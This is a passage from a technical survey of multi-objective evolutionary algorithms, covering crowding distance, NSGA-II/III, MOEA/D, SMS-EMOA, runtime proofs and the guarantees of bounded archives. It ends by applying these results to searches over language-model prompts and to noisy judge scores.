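MOEA/D, by Zhang and Li, splits the task into many single-objective subproblems, each with its own weight vector, and solves them together. It keeps the best candidate found for each subproblem, so a candidate that is excellent for one trade-off doesn't displace candidates that are better for others. If the subproblems use weighted sums, MOEA/D cannot keep a candidate in a dent of the front, for the reason given earlier, but other formulas avoid this problem. The version that Ishibuchi and Pang ran scores a candidate by its distance along the subproblem's line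 plus five times its distance away from the line. With the three lines above, this formula also selects A, C and E.

The four alternative rules and the sequential version of NSGA-II give the same result on this small example, but their results differ more on real fronts. Ishibuchi and Pang explain that NSGA-III and MOEA/D tend towards the points where their lines meet the front, while SMS-EMOA tends towards the set with the largest hypervolume, which is unevenly spaced on a curved front. A designer who cares about one region can place more reference points there. Focusing on one region is harder with crowding distance.

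### Coverage with two objectives

Theorists study these rules on problems simple enough for proofs. Their standard test is OneMinMax, where each candidate is a string of $n$ bits and the two objectives are to maximize the number of zeros and the number of ones. Every string is Pareto-optimal, because adding a one means removing a zero. The front has $n+1$ points, one for each possible number of ones. Since the search doesn't have to improve candidates to reach the front, it can fail to cover the front only by failing to reach or keep different trade-offs.

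Even here, NSGA-II needs a population larger than the number of trade-offs. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, report earlier proofs that a population of exactly $n+1$ misses a constant fraction of the front for exponential time, while a population of size $N \ge 4(n+1)$ covers it in an expected $O(Nn\log n)$ evaluations. The factor of four comes from duplicates. When several candidates have identical scores, only the two at the edges of their block in each sorted list have a neighbour with a different score. With two objectives, at most four of them can have a positive crowding distance. A population with four places per trade-off can hold all of these, so at least one candidate for each trade-off survives.

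Few real searches can keep a candidate for every trade-off, so it also matters how well a smaller population spreads out. On OneMinMax with 100 bits, the best 11 candidates would have 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 ones. *Proven Approximation Guarantees in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Alghouass, Doerr and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simple version of SPEA2 that creates one child at a time reaches this optimal spread in an expected $O(\mu^2 n\log\mu\log n)$ evaluations, where $n$ is the number of bits and the population size $\mu$ is at most $n/3$. The best guarantee for a comparable NSGA-II allows gaps about twice as large as the ideal. The paper also identifies nearly optimal populations from which NSGA-II, with overwhelming probability, needs more than polynomial time to reach the optimal spread.

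Ishibuchi and Pang did get even spacing from NSGA-II when it deleted one candidate at a time, but their front was continuous and they judged the spacing from plots. The proof requires every gap to be exactly right on a front of whole numbers. A designer choosing among trade-offs probably wouldn't notice the difference between nearly optimal and optimal spacing. The stronger practical argument for SPEA2 may be that, according to *Improved Runtime Guarantees for the SPEA2 Multi-Objective Optimizer* (2025), its performance depends less on the population size, although its distances take more computation.

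For NSGA-III, the right number of reference points depends on whether the population can hold the whole front. *The First Theoretical Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III* (2025) studies OneMinMax with a population too small to hold it. If the reference points don't outnumber the population, the largest gap along the front eventually falls to about 2.2 times the ideal. If they do, NSGA-III may spread solutions badly, as the paper shows with examples and confirms in experiments. However, existing proofs that NSGA-III covers a complete front require more reference points than the front has trade-offs.

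### Three or more objectives

On versions of OneMinMax with three or more objectives, NSGA-II fails to cover the Pareto front even with a large population. Zheng and Doerr created versions with four, six or more objectives by splitting the bits into blocks and counting the zeros and ones in each, and they also defined a three-objective version. Every string is still Pareto-optimal. They proved that if the population is at most a constant multiple of the front's size, then with probability close to 1, NSGA-II misses a constant fraction of the front for a time exponential in that size. This holds however the search creates children, and deleting candidates one at a time doesn't prevent it.

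The cause is that crowding distance adds up gaps from separate lists, and the neighbours in those lists may be entirely different candidates. Zheng and Doerr illustrate this with five candidates, each scored on four objectives:

| Candidate | Scores |
|---|---|
| P | (99, 101, 0, 200) |
| Q | (101, 99, 0, 200) |
| R | (0, 200, 99, 101) |
| S | (0, 200, 101, 99) |
| T | (100, 100, 100, 100) |

P and Q are nearly identical, and so are R and S. T is far from all of them and is the only balanced compromise. NSGA-II deletes T first, though a sensible rule would protect it, because T has the smallest crowding distance. T's score lies between those of P and Q on the first two objectives, and between those of R and S on the last two. On each objective, the two scores on either side of T's are 2 apart out of a range of 101, so T's crowding distance is 8/101, or about 0.08. Every other candidate gets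 at least 0.98 from each objective.

This cannot happen with two objectives. If no candidate dominates another, sorting them by one objective reverses their order on the other, so each candidate has the same neighbours in both lists.

The proof uses a simpler consequence of the separate lists, which is that many candidates tie in each one. In Zheng and Doerr's experiment with 40 bits and four objectives, each objective takes only 21 values, but the front has $21^2=441$ points, so 21 trade-offs share each value. Candidates with the same value form a tied block in that objective's sorted list, and only the two at the edges of the block get a positive gap. Across all four lists, at most $4 \times 21 \times 2 = 168$ candidates can have a positive crowding distance. The smallest population in the experiment was 1,764, so the program chose from 3,528 parents and children, at least 3,360 of which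 had a distance of zero. It deleted 1,764 of those at random. Each generation lost some trade-offs by chance while finding others, and coverage stalled.

Larger populations helped only slightly. Even a population of 112,896, or 256 candidates for each of the 441 points on the front, did not cover the whole front in 1,000 generations. GSEMO, a very simple algorithm that keeps one candidate for every undominated combination of scores and has no limit on population size, covered the front after about 88,400 evaluations on average. NSGA-II with its smallest population used almost 1.8 million evaluations without covering it.

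Rules that compare whole sets of scores avoid the problem if the population is large enough. *A Mathematical Runtime Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III (NSGA-III)* (2022) proved that NSGA-III covers the three-objective front in an expected $O(n\log n)$ generations if the population is at least as large as the front and there are somewhat more reference points than points on the front. Zheng (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of the SMS-EMOA for Many-Objective Optimization*, gave a general condition under which SMS-EMOA never loses a Pareto-optimal combination of scores. The bounds for SMS-EMOA in *Near-Tight Runtime Guarantees* require a population as large as the largest possible set of candidates that have different scores and don't dominate one another.

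Zheng and colleagues instead repaired crowding distance. Their *truthful crowding distance* still sorts the candidates by each objective, best first. In each list, the program looks at all the candidates ahead of $x$ and finds the one closest to $x$, measured by the total difference over all objectives after rescaling. It adds up these smallest distances, one from each list:

$$t(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \min_{y \text{ ahead of } x \text{ in list } i}\ \sum_{a=1}^{m}\frac{|f_a(y)-f_a(x)|}{f_a^{\max}-f_a^{\min}}$$

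The first candidate in any list gets an infinite distance. A candidate can now have a small distance only if a single other candidate is close to it on every objective. In the example, T is 2 units away from each of the other four, so its distance rises from 0.08 to 8. P, Q, R and S each either come first in some list or get a distance of about 6 or less, so T is no longer the first to be removed.

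The new measure also handles duplicates better. If the program breaks ties in the same order in every list, exactly one candidate in each group with identical scores has a positive distance. Selection therefore removes the other copies first, and a population no larger than the front is enough to keep every trade-off. Zheng and colleagues proved that NSGA-II with this measure covers the fronts of four standard families of bit-string problems in polynomial time, for any constant number of objectives. These include OneMinMax and OneJumpZeroJump, a two-sided version of Jump in which a gap of low scores separates the extremes from the rest of the front. The time to compute the distances grows with the square of the number of candidates, but so does the time usually needed to sort them by dominance.

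### Populations that grow during the run

A population large enough to hold the whole front wastes evaluations early on, before the search has found most of the front. In *Speeding Up the NSGA-II via Dynamic Population Sizes*, Doerr, Krejca and Wietheger (2025) start with four candidates and double the population after every $\tau$ evaluations, up to a maximum. On two-objective OneMinMax with a well-chosen $\tau$, this covers the front in $O(n\log^2 n)$ evaluations with high probability, compared with $\Theta(n^2\log n)$ for the best fixed size. For 1,000 bits, ignoring constants, these are about 100,000 and 10 million evaluations.

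The saving comes mainly from reaching the two ends of the front sooner. To get from nearly all ones to all ones, the search has to mutate one of its few most extreme candidates. With four candidates, it picks any given one about a quarter of the time, but with 4,000 it spends nearly all its evaluations on other candidates. Once it has found both ends, a growing population quickly fills the gaps between them.

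If $\tau$ is too short, the population reaches its maximum size before the search has found the ends of the front, and the advantage largely disappears. If $\tau$ is too long, the run takes proportionally longer. Doerr and colleagues avoid choosing $\tau$ by running several values concurrently, which adds another logarithmic factor to the runtime. They tend to prefer a growing population to a small one with a passive archive, because only the few candidates in the small population can become parents, and these may be unable to reach the whole front.

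Opris (2026), in *Provable Speedups From Dynamic Population Sizes in Evolutionary Algorithms for Multiobjective Optimization*, sets the population size of NSGA-II to four times the number of different undominated combinations of scores among parents and children. The population can therefore shrink as well as grow. The factor of four is the same one that keeps duplicates from displacing trade-offs.

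He tested the idea on CLIMB, an artificial two-objective problem where the search must first climb towards the front. During the climb, both objectives reward the same changes, so each improvement dominates all earlier candidates and the population shrinks to a few. With $n$ bits and a front of $\ell$ points, a fixed population of at least $4\ell$ needs on the order of $\ell n$ evaluations just to find one Pareto-optimal candidate. For 10,000 bits and a front of 100 points, ignoring constants, that is a million evaluations, while the adaptive version covers the entire front in about 100,000. This advantage depends on the front being small and hard to reach. If the front is very small, a fixed population adds few evaluations anyway, and if it is large, both methods spend most of their time covering it.

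### From bit strings to prompts and controllers

All these proofs concern bit strings with exact scores, and on most of the test problems, flipping one bit moves a candidate to a neighbouring trade-off. Nobody knows how closely a language model rewriting a prompt resembles this. Zheng and Doerr expect crowding distance to fail on many other problems with three or more objectives, including continuous ones, and their five-candidate example doesn't depend on bits. But they proved the exponential delay only for OneMinMax, and only conjectured it for two closely related benchmarks.

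The counting argument behind that proof doesn't apply to small populations. Suppose a search scores prompts on three objectives, each as a percentage of 100 test questions. Each score takes at most 101 values, so the bound allows up to 606 candidates with positive crowding distance. That is far more than a population of 32, so the search won't have to delete candidates mostly at random. It can still lose an isolated compromise like T, because that can happen with only five candidates.

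Full coverage is also impractical when each candidate needs many model answers to evaluate. If each candidate had to answer 256 prompts, as in EvoPref, a population matching the 441-point front would need 112,896 model answers per generation. The guarantees described above for populations smaller than the front all concern OneMinMax with two objectives. Prompt search usually involves a few dozen candidates and three or four objectives, so the choice of rule there rests on experiments and on examples like T.

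The experiments don't all favour the newer rules. In Ishibuchi and Pang's plots for three-objective test problems, NSGA-II's populations look random, while those of NSGA-III, MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA are regularly spaced. Deleting one candidate at a time brought no clear improvement on these problems. But they also cite recent comparisons on real-world problems, where NSGA-II usually worked well and often beat newer algorithms that clearly outperform it on artificial tests. Regular spacing may matter less on real problems than finding good candidates, and a grid of reference lines is less useful if the front is irregular and many lines miss it.

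## What a bounded archive can guarantee

An archive with a fixed number of places can get worse over time, even if it rejects every candidate that a current member dominates. Suppose a search for robot controllers has an archive with three places and scores each controller on energy use and tracking error, with lower better on both. When there are four undominated candidates, the program deletes the one with the smallest crowding distance.

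The archive holds (0, 10), (2, 7) and (10, 0). Two more candidates arrive, first (7, 4) and then (6, 8). Both objectives range from 0 to 10 throughout, which gives these crowding distances:

| | (0, 10) | (2, 7) | (6, 8) | (7, 4) | (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When (7, 4) arrives | infinite | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | not there yet | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 | infinite |
| When (6, 8) arrives | infinite | gone | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | infinite |

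The program deletes (2, 7) to make room for (7, 4), and then deletes (7, 4) to make room for (6, 8). The archive now holds (0, 10), (6, 8) and (10, 0). This is worse than the original, because (2, 7) beats (6, 8) on both objectives and the other two members are the same. The program accepted (6, 8) only because it compares new candidates with the ones it still stores, and it had already deleted (2, 7).

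Li and colleagues call this deterioration, and they show that it also occurs with methods that don't use crowding distance. NSGA-III favours candidates close to a reference line. Suppose an archive has one place, its reference line is the diagonal, and the objectives aren't rescaled. Then (6, 4) replaces (2, 5) because it is closer to the diagonal, and (5, 5) replaces (6, 4) because it lies on the diagonal. But (2, 5) dominates (5, 5). The version of MOEA/D that penalises distance from the line can deteriorate in one step, by replacing (2, 5) directly with (5, 5).

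Deterioration also happens in ordinary runs. Li and colleagues report that, on some test problems, most of the final population of NSGA-II, SPEA2 and MOEA/D was inferior to candidates that the same run had found and discarded. *An Archive Can Bring Provable Speed-ups in Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Bian, Ren and colleagues, 2024) cites another problem on which this was true of nearly half the final population of NSGA-II and MOEA/D. According to *An Empirical Investigation*, many papers have reported dramatic swings in quality during a search, on both real-world and artificial problems.

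### Six properties

Li and colleagues define six properties that an archive might have. Here $A_t$ is the archive after step $t$, $\hat A_t$ is the set of its undominated members, $Y_t$ is the set of all candidates that have arrived by step $t$, and $N$ is the number of places in the archive. $Y$ is the set of all possible score combinations, and $Y^*$ is its Pareto front. $x \prec y$ means that $x$ dominates $y$. $A \triangleleft B$ means that $A$ is *better* than $B$: for every member of $B$, some member of $A$ equals or dominates it, but not the other way round.

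| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-subset | No candidate seen so far dominates an undominated member | no $a \in \hat A_t$, $s \in Y_t$ with $s \prec a$ |
| Point-monotone | No earlier member dominates a later one | no $a \in \hat A_t$, $a' \in \hat A_{t+i}$ with $a \prec a'$ |
| Set-monotone | No earlier archive is better than a later one | no $t, i$ with $A_t \triangleleft A_{t+i}$ |
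| Limit-stable | The archive eventually stops changing | some $t$ with $A_{t+i} = A_t$ for all $i$ |
| Limit-Pareto-subset | It stops changing, and its undominated members are Pareto-optimal | as above, and $\hat A_t \subseteq Y^*$ |
| Limit-optimal | It stops changing, and no set of at most $N$ candidates is better | as above, and no $B \subseteq Y$ with $\lvert B\rvert \le N$ and $B \triangleleft \hat A_t$ |

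The properties whose names begin with "limit" only have to hold after some finite time, and only if every possible score combination can keep arriving indefinitely. The other properties must hold at every step, regardless of which score combinations arrive.

The three-place archive above lacks all three step-by-step properties. To see how point-monotone and set-monotone differ, suppose it had ended as (0, 10), (6, 8) and (7, 1). The earlier member (2, 7) still dominates (6, 8), so the archive would not be point-monotone. But no earlier member equals or dominates (7, 1), so the original archive would not be better as a whole.

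Limit-optimality does not guarantee that an archive's points are spread along the Pareto front. For an archive with $N$ places, any $N$ different points on the front are limit-optimal, because a better set would have to contain all of them and at least one more. If the front has 1,000 points and the archive has ten places, ten neighbouring points at one end would qualify. A designer who wants a range of trade-offs therefore needs a separate guarantee about spread.

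Li and colleagues also write that every set-monotone archive is limit-stable, but this requires a rule for ties. Suppose an archive holds one candidate, and two candidates scoring (0, 2) and (2, 0) have equal hypervolume. A program that accepts newcomers unless the hypervolume falls can swap the two forever without making the archive worse. Keeping the old member in a tie prevents this. Ties are common when scores are fractions of a small test set.

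The next table follows their classification. "Spreads out" means that the archive does not settle in a small region of the front, and "size under control" means that the user can set a maximum size and the archive reaches it where possible.

| Archive rule | Pareto-subset | Point-monotone | Set-monotone | Limit-stable | Limit-Pareto-subset | Limit-optimal | Spreads out | Size under control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
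| NSGA-II, SPEA2, NSGA-III | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Dominating archive | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Epsilon-approximate | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Epsilon-Pareto | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| MOEA/D, distance penalty | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| MOEA/D, Tchebycheff | no | if | if | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
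| Hypervolume, fixed reference point | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SMS-EMOA, moving reference point | no | no | if | if | if | if | yes | yes |
| Multi-level grid | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"If" means that the property holds only while the point the rule measures from stays fixed or, for the limit properties, once that point settles. The Tchebycheff version of MOEA/D scores a candidate by its largest weighted distance from the ideal point on any objective, and it never scores a dominated candidate strictly better than the one that dominates it.

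The dominating archive has five of the six properties but is the least useful archive in the table. When full, it accepts a new candidate only if the candidate dominates a member, so the archive stays close to its first members. It can also accept a candidate worse than one it rejected earlier. Suppose lower values are better and an archive with two places holds (2, 6) and (3, 5). It rejects (8, 1) because it is full and (8, 1) dominates neither member. Then (1, 4) replaces both members because it dominates them, which frees a place. The archive then accepts (9, 2), although (8, 1) was better on both objectives.

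An archive with good theoretical properties still needs a good spread of candidates, and Li and colleagues do not claim that archives without any of these properties do worse in practice. They also argue for the properties only when the archive is used to store the best candidates for a person to choose from. A population used to produce new candidates may benefit from keeping some inferior ones.

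### Why no bounded archive is always optimal

An ideal archive with $N$ places would always hold $N$ of the undominated candidates seen so far, or all of them if there were fewer. Knowles and Corne proved that no rule can guarantee this. *On Sequential Online Archiving of Objective Vectors* (López-Ibáñez, Knowles and Laumanns, 2011) explains that this is because the program has to choose what to delete before the next candidate arrives.

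A small case shows why. An archive with three places receives (0, 9), (3, 6), (6, 3) and (9, 0), and must delete one.

Suppose the archive deletes (0, 9) or (3, 6), and (6, 0) arrives next. The new candidate dominates (6, 3) and (9, 0) but not (0, 9) or (3, 6). Three of the candidates seen so far, (0, 9), (3, 6) and (6, 0), are now undominated, but the archive holds only two of them.

If it deletes (6, 3) or (9, 0) instead, and (0, 6) arrives next, the new candidate dominates (0, 9) and (3, 6), so the archive again holds two undominated candidates where it could have held three. The same construction works for any larger archive. No deletion rule avoids the problem, because whichever candidate it deletes, some next candidate would make that choice wrong.

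So a bounded archive must either leave some places empty, as the epsilon-Pareto archive does, or fill them all and become optimal only eventually.

### How an archive settles on an optimal set

Archives of the second kind use an *indicator*, a single number that rates the whole set. Hypervolume is the best-known example. Li and colleagues proved that an archive is limit-optimal if it follows these rules each time a candidate arrives:

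1. If a member equals or dominates the newcomer, reject it.
2. Otherwise, remove any members that the newcomer dominates. If the rest and the newcomer fit into $N$ places, keep them all.
3. If they don't fit, find the member whose replacement by the newcomer gives the best indicator value. Make the swap only if it strictly improves the indicator.

The first step of the proof is to show that the archive never returns to an earlier state. The indicator never gets worse, so its value would have to stay constant until the archive returned. This rules out swaps under rule 3 and leaves only changes under rule 2. Each of these adds a new candidate, which can then be removed only by a candidate that dominates it, so these changes can never restore an earlier archive.

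With finitely many possible scores there are finitely many possible archives. A process that never revisits one must stop changing.

Every member of the final archive must be Pareto-optimal. If one were not, some Pareto-optimal candidate would dominate it, and by assumption that candidate would turn up again. Rule 2 would then admit it, so the archive would not be final. Rule 2 would also admit any missing part of the front if places were still free. The final archive therefore contains either the whole front or $N$ different points on it, and both count as optimal.

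This works even for indicators that sometimes give a better set the same score as a worse one. For example, {(0, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0)} is better than {(0, 1), (1, 0)}. Hypervolume always gives the better set a higher score in such cases, but some other indicators may score the two sets equally. The indicator only has to avoid scoring the worse set higher, because rule 2 fills free places without using it. Older archives based on such indicators are not limit-optimal because they accept duplicates, which can take up places needed for new trade-offs.

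Zitzler and colleagues proved that an archive which replaces one member at a time and never lets the hypervolume fall can get stuck below the largest hypervolume possible for its size. Its members are then Pareto-optimal, but a different selection would have covered the front better. Li and colleagues cite this proof, but they overstate the guarantee by saying that an archive which deletes the member with the smallest hypervolume contribution, measured from a fixed reference point, eventually reaches that maximum.

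SMS-EMOA is less reliable because it usually moves its reference point to just beyond the worst scores of the current candidates. Li and colleagues give a four-step example in which an archive with room for two candidates deteriorates when the reference point is set one unit beyond the worst score on each objective. The coordinates below reproduce the hypervolume contributions in their example.

| Arrival | Reference point | Contributions | Deleted |
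|---|---|---|---|
| The archive holds (2, 4) and (4, 3) | | | |
| (7, 0) | (8, 5) | (2, 4): 2; (4, 3): 3; (7, 0): 3 | (2, 4) |
| (0.5, 6) | (8, 7) | (0.5, 6): 3.5; (4, 3): 9; (7, 0): 3 | (7, 0) |
| (2, 5) | (5, 7) | (0.5, 6): 1.5; (2, 5): 2; (4, 3): 2 | (0.5, 6) |

The archive began with (2, 4) and (4, 3) and ended with (2, 5) and (4, 3), even though (2, 4) dominates (2, 5). Each deletion was correct for the reference point in use at the time. A fixed reference point would have prevented this, because the total hypervolume could not have fallen.

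### The epsilon-Pareto archive

The archive in *Combining convergence and diversity in evolutionary multiobjective optimization* (Laumanns, Thiele and colleagues, 2002) is guaranteed to contain a close substitute for every candidate seen so far, but it is not guaranteed to fill a given number of places.

Closeness means *epsilon-dominance*. With positive scores and lower values better, $x$ epsilon-dominates $y$ if

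$$f_i(x) \le (1+\varepsilon)\, f_i(y) \quad \text{for every objective } i.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a candidate can stand in for another if it is at most 10% worse on each objective.

The archive divides objective space into boxes. On each objective, the box number of a candidate is

$$b_i(x)=\left\lfloor \frac{\log f_i(x)}{\log(1+\varepsilon)} \right\rfloor ,$$

so two scores with the same number differ by a factor of less than $1+\varepsilon$. When a candidate arrives, the program compares box numbers before it looks at the scores themselves:

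1. If the newcomer's box dominates any occupied boxes, the newcomer enters and the occupants of those boxes leave.
2. If the newcomer's own box has an occupant, the newcomer replaces it only if it dominates it.
3. If no occupied box equals or dominates the newcomer's box, the newcomer enters.
4. In all other cases, the program rejects it.

Applying these rules to the opening example requires adding one to every score, because the logarithm is defined only for positive numbers. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the archive starts with (1, 11), (3, 8) and (11, 1), in boxes (0, 10), (4, 9) and (10, 0). The candidate (8, 5) belongs to box (9, 7) and enters without displacing anything. The next candidate, (7, 9), belongs to box (8, 9). The program rejects this candidate because box (4, 9) dominates its box, so the deterioration from the start of this section doesn't occur. But the archive now has four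 members instead of three.

The archive always holds a close substitute for any candidate seen so far, because some occupied box equals or dominates that candidate's box. The archive replaces a candidate only with a better one in the same box or with one in a box that dominates the old box.

The rule for shared boxes explains why no candidate seen so far dominates a member. Suppose $e$ occupies a box and the program rejects $f$ from the same box because neither dominates the other. After that, only a candidate that dominates $e$ can take the box. Such a candidate can't be worse than $f$ on every objective, because $f$ would then dominate $e$ too. López-Ibáñez and colleagues describe this as the only bounded archive in their survey whose members are always Pareto-optimal among the candidates seen so far.

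Its size depends on the number of boxes. If every score lies between 1 and $K$, each of the $m$ objectives has about $\log K/\log(1+\varepsilon)$ intervals. No occupied box dominates another, so once the box numbers on all objectives but one are fixed, at most one box can have an occupant. This gives a bound of about

$$\left(\frac{\log K}{\log(1+\varepsilon)}\right)^{m-1}.$$

For $K=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the fraction is 48.3. The number of intervals must be whole, so there are 49, numbered 0 to 48, and an archive for two objectives can reach 49 members.

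| Objectives | Bound from the formula | Counting whole intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 49 |
| 3 | 2,335 | 2,401 |
| 5 | 5.45 million | 5.76 million |

A 10% tolerance is therefore practical for two objectives, but for five it guarantees nothing useful about memory.

Choosing the archive size first and solving for the tolerance gives equally discouraging results. *The Cone ε-Dominance* (Batista, Campelo and colleagues, 2020) analyzes boxes of equal width, where the tolerance ε is a fixed number of points and the bound on archive size is $((K-1)/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$. With scores from 1 to 100 and room for 100 members, the tolerance is 1 point for two objectives, about 10 for three and 31 for five. If the front is not a straight line or a plane, the archive usually ends up far smaller than the bound, so the designer accepts a coarse tolerance and still gets fewer than 100 candidates.

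Batista and colleagues also point out that the method tends to lose the ends of the front. Suppose a new candidate in the example scores (1.2, 9). Its box, (0, 9), dominates the boxes of both (1, 11) and (3, 8), so the program deletes both, although the new candidate dominates neither. The new candidate is at most 25% worse than either of them on any objective, as guaranteed, but the archive has lost its lowest score on the first objective. The candidate with that score may be the most informative one for a company that wants to see how far refusal can go.

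The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is also hard to adjust during the run. López-Ibáñez and colleagues describe a scheme that raises $\varepsilon$ whenever the archive would exceed its limit. The scheme cannot lower $\varepsilon$ again, so if $\varepsilon$ becomes too large, the archive stores too few candidates.

The multi-level grid archive avoids this. It applies ordinary dominance until it is full, then compares candidates by boxes, using the finest grid on which one candidate's box equals or dominates another's. *Stochastic convergence of random search to fixed size Pareto set approximations* (Laumanns, 2018) proved that with at most $k$ places, the archive converges with probability one to Pareto-optimal candidates that epsilon-dominate the entire front. The tolerance, epsilon, is the cell width of the finest grid on which $k$ candidates can cover the front. Limit-optimality gives no such guarantee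 about spread. The archive's updates also stay fast with many objectives, unlike exact hypervolume updates. But Li and colleagues report that it, too, is unlikely to keep the ends of the front and that it spaces its members unevenly.

### When a language model proposes and another judges

These results assume a finite set of possible scores, candidates that can always turn up again, exact scores that never change and, for hypervolume, a fixed reference point. A search over prompts easily meets some of these assumptions but barely meets others.

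Finiteness is usually no problem. If each objective is a share of 100 test questions, two objectives allow only $101^2 = 10{,}201$ combinations. A judge that returns decimal scores is closer to a continuous scale, where exact repeats are too rare to rely on. *Computing a Finite Size Representation of the Set of Approximate Solutions* (Schütze, Coello Coello and colleagues, 2008) proves convergence for continuous problems, assuming instead that the search eventually samples every neighbourhood of every solution, however small, and that the objectives change smoothly. It is hard to say what a small neighbourhood of a prompt would be, and one changed word can completely alter an assistant's behaviour, so it is simpler to round the judge's scores.

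The assumption that every candidate can return is plausible in theory but of little use in practice. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every text of limited length some probability, and the assumption requires only the same combination of scores to return, not the same wording. However, many systems sample only from the most likely next words, which makes some texts impossible. A mutator that edits existing prompts may also be unable to get from the current archive to a distant one.

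Even where the assumption holds, the theorems don't bound how long convergence takes. Suppose each new prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a particular Pareto-optimal combination of scores. A search with 32 candidates per generation produces 3,200 prompts in 100 generations. If the archive discards that combination, the chance that it reappears within another 3,200 prompts is about 27%. When a search can run only a limited number of evaluations, the step-by-step properties therefore matter more than the limit properties. The epsilon-Pareto archive has all three step-by-step properties for any sequence of candidates, and a hypervolume archive with a fixed reference point is at least set-monotone.

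The assumption that fails most seriously is that scores are exact. In the earlier example, the company's prompt B scores 0.80 on both helpfulness and refusal, where higher is better. Suppose a new prompt has true scores of 0.78 and 0.79, but the judge happens to give it 0.82 and 0.81. The new prompt appears to dominate B, so the program replaces B with it, which makes the archive worse even though the recorded scores improve. The program then also rejects a third prompt that truly scores 0.81 on both, because the inflated scores dominate it.

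Every property in the table can hold for recorded scores while the true quality falls, because the archive uses dominance to make permanent decisions from single measurements. The epsilon-Pareto archive has the same problem, since a small error can push a candidate across a box boundary. Rescoring members helps to identify those with lucky scores, but it changes the scores on which the proofs rely, and it may show that B was better only after the program has deleted it. Bian and colleagues mention that theorists have begun to study multi-objective search under noise, but the archive theorems above all assume exact scores.

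Scores can also change because the target or the judge changes. If developers retrain the target on the attacks found so far, the old scores were measured on a model that is no longer the target. If a provider updates the judge, old and new scores are no longer on the same scale. Either way, the program has to rescore the whole archive before comparing candidates, and the guarantees apply anew from that point.

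The reference point is easy to set when every score is a share between 0 and 1, because the worst possible result is known in advance. If the company sets it at (0, 0), a prompt that makes the model refuse everything adds no hypervolume, because its helpfulness is 0. A full archive will therefore drop that prompt first, which suits most designers. Objectives such as prompt length or running cost have no natural worst value, so the designer has to set a cap. Li and colleagues warn that a reference point too close to the front or too far from it can lead to a poor spread.

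### Keeping everything

The impossibility result applies only to archives with a size limit. *When to Truncate the Archive?* (2025) reports growing interest in very large or unlimited archives, because computers can now hold them and because final populations poorly represent the best candidates found. Li and colleagues note that if the program stores every undominated candidate and selects small sets from that store as needed, no set can include a candidate inferior to one selected earlier.

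An unlimited archive also removes the influence of arrival order. Li and colleagues report that common archive rules can produce very different results when the same candidates arrive in a different order. They note that few studies have examined this effect, although search methods differ widely in the order they produce candidates. Some produce many very similar candidates in a row, as a mutator would if it made several edits of one prompt before moving to the next.

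The main drawback of an archive without a size limit is computation time. A fast search on a continuous problem may find millions of undominated candidates, and comparing each newcomer with all of them becomes slow. Prompt searches rarely find that many. The 3,200 prompts in the example above would fit into a few megabytes, so there is little reason to delete any, even the dominated ones. Keeping dominated prompts would let the company recover prompt B once a second round of scoring had shown that its rival was worse than it first appeared. Adapters and network weights take up more space, so an archive of them may need a limit.

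### Archives that speed up the search

An archive can also speed up the search, because the population no longer has to store every trade-off. Without an archive, the proofs described in the previous section require a population at least as large as the front.

Bian and colleagues proved that NSGA-II with an unlimited archive that only stores candidates finds the whole front of OneMinMax, on strings of $n$ bits, in an expected $O(\mu n \log n)$ evaluations for any population size $\mu \ge 4$. The best earlier bound for NSGA-II without an archive has the same form, but requires $\mu \ge 2(n+1)$. For 1,000 bits, ignoring constants, the bound is about 40,000 evaluations for four candidates with an archive, compared with 20 million for 2,002 candidates without one.

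A population of four is enough because at most four candidates can have infinite crowding distance, so the population never loses the strings with the most ones and the most zeros. It reaches the all-ones and all-zeros strings in an expected $O(n\log n)$ generations. After that, new trade-offs come mainly from crossover. Joining the first $k$ bits of the all-zeros string to the remaining bits of the all-ones string gives a string with exactly $k$ zeros, so crossover can produce any trade-off. The archive keeps that string even if the population discards it immediately.

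For SMS-EMOA, a population of two is enough. On a second test problem, LeadingOnesTrailingZeroes, most strings are not Pareto-optimal, so the search must first reach the Pareto front. A constant population with an archive again improves the bound by a factor of about $n$, from order $n^3$ to order $n^2$.

These comparisons are between upper bounds, so the method with the larger bound might be faster than its bound suggests. Bian and colleagues checked this with 1,000 runs for each of several string lengths from 10 to 50 bits, and the archive clearly reduced the number of evaluations. The proofs rely on crossover between two extremes, but joining half of a very strict prompt to half of a very permissive one probably wouldn't produce a good compromise as reliably.

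A small population can also get stuck if its archive only stores candidates and never feeds them back into the search. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Not Just for Archiving*, proved this for SMS-EMOA without crossover on OneJumpZeroJump with a gap of $k$ bits before each end of the front. With a population of two and such an archive, the expected time to find the front is $n^{\Omega(n)}$, which is worse than exponential. The two candidates can move apart early on and skip trade-offs in the middle while these are easy to reach. Later, no candidate in the population is close enough to reach them easily.

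Ren and colleagues fix this by drawing each parent from the population with probability one half and from the archive otherwise. This lowers the expected time to $O(\mu n^k)$ for any population of at least two. The bound is about a factor of $n$ lower than the best known bound for a large population without an archive, which needs at least $n-2k+3$ candidates.

Their second problem adds a stepping stone inside each gap, $a$ bits from the middle part of the front and $k-a$ bits from the end. The stepping stones are Pareto-optimal, but their scores lie very close to those of other candidates, so a selection rule that looks for gaps in objective space deletes them. If the archive only stores candidates, the expected time is at least of order $n^k$, provided that $k \ge 13$, $a \ge k/4$ and the population is too small to hold the middle of the front. With reuse and a constant population, it is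 at most of order

$$\max\left\{\frac{n^{a}}{k},\; n^{k-a+1},\; n^2\log n\right\}.$$

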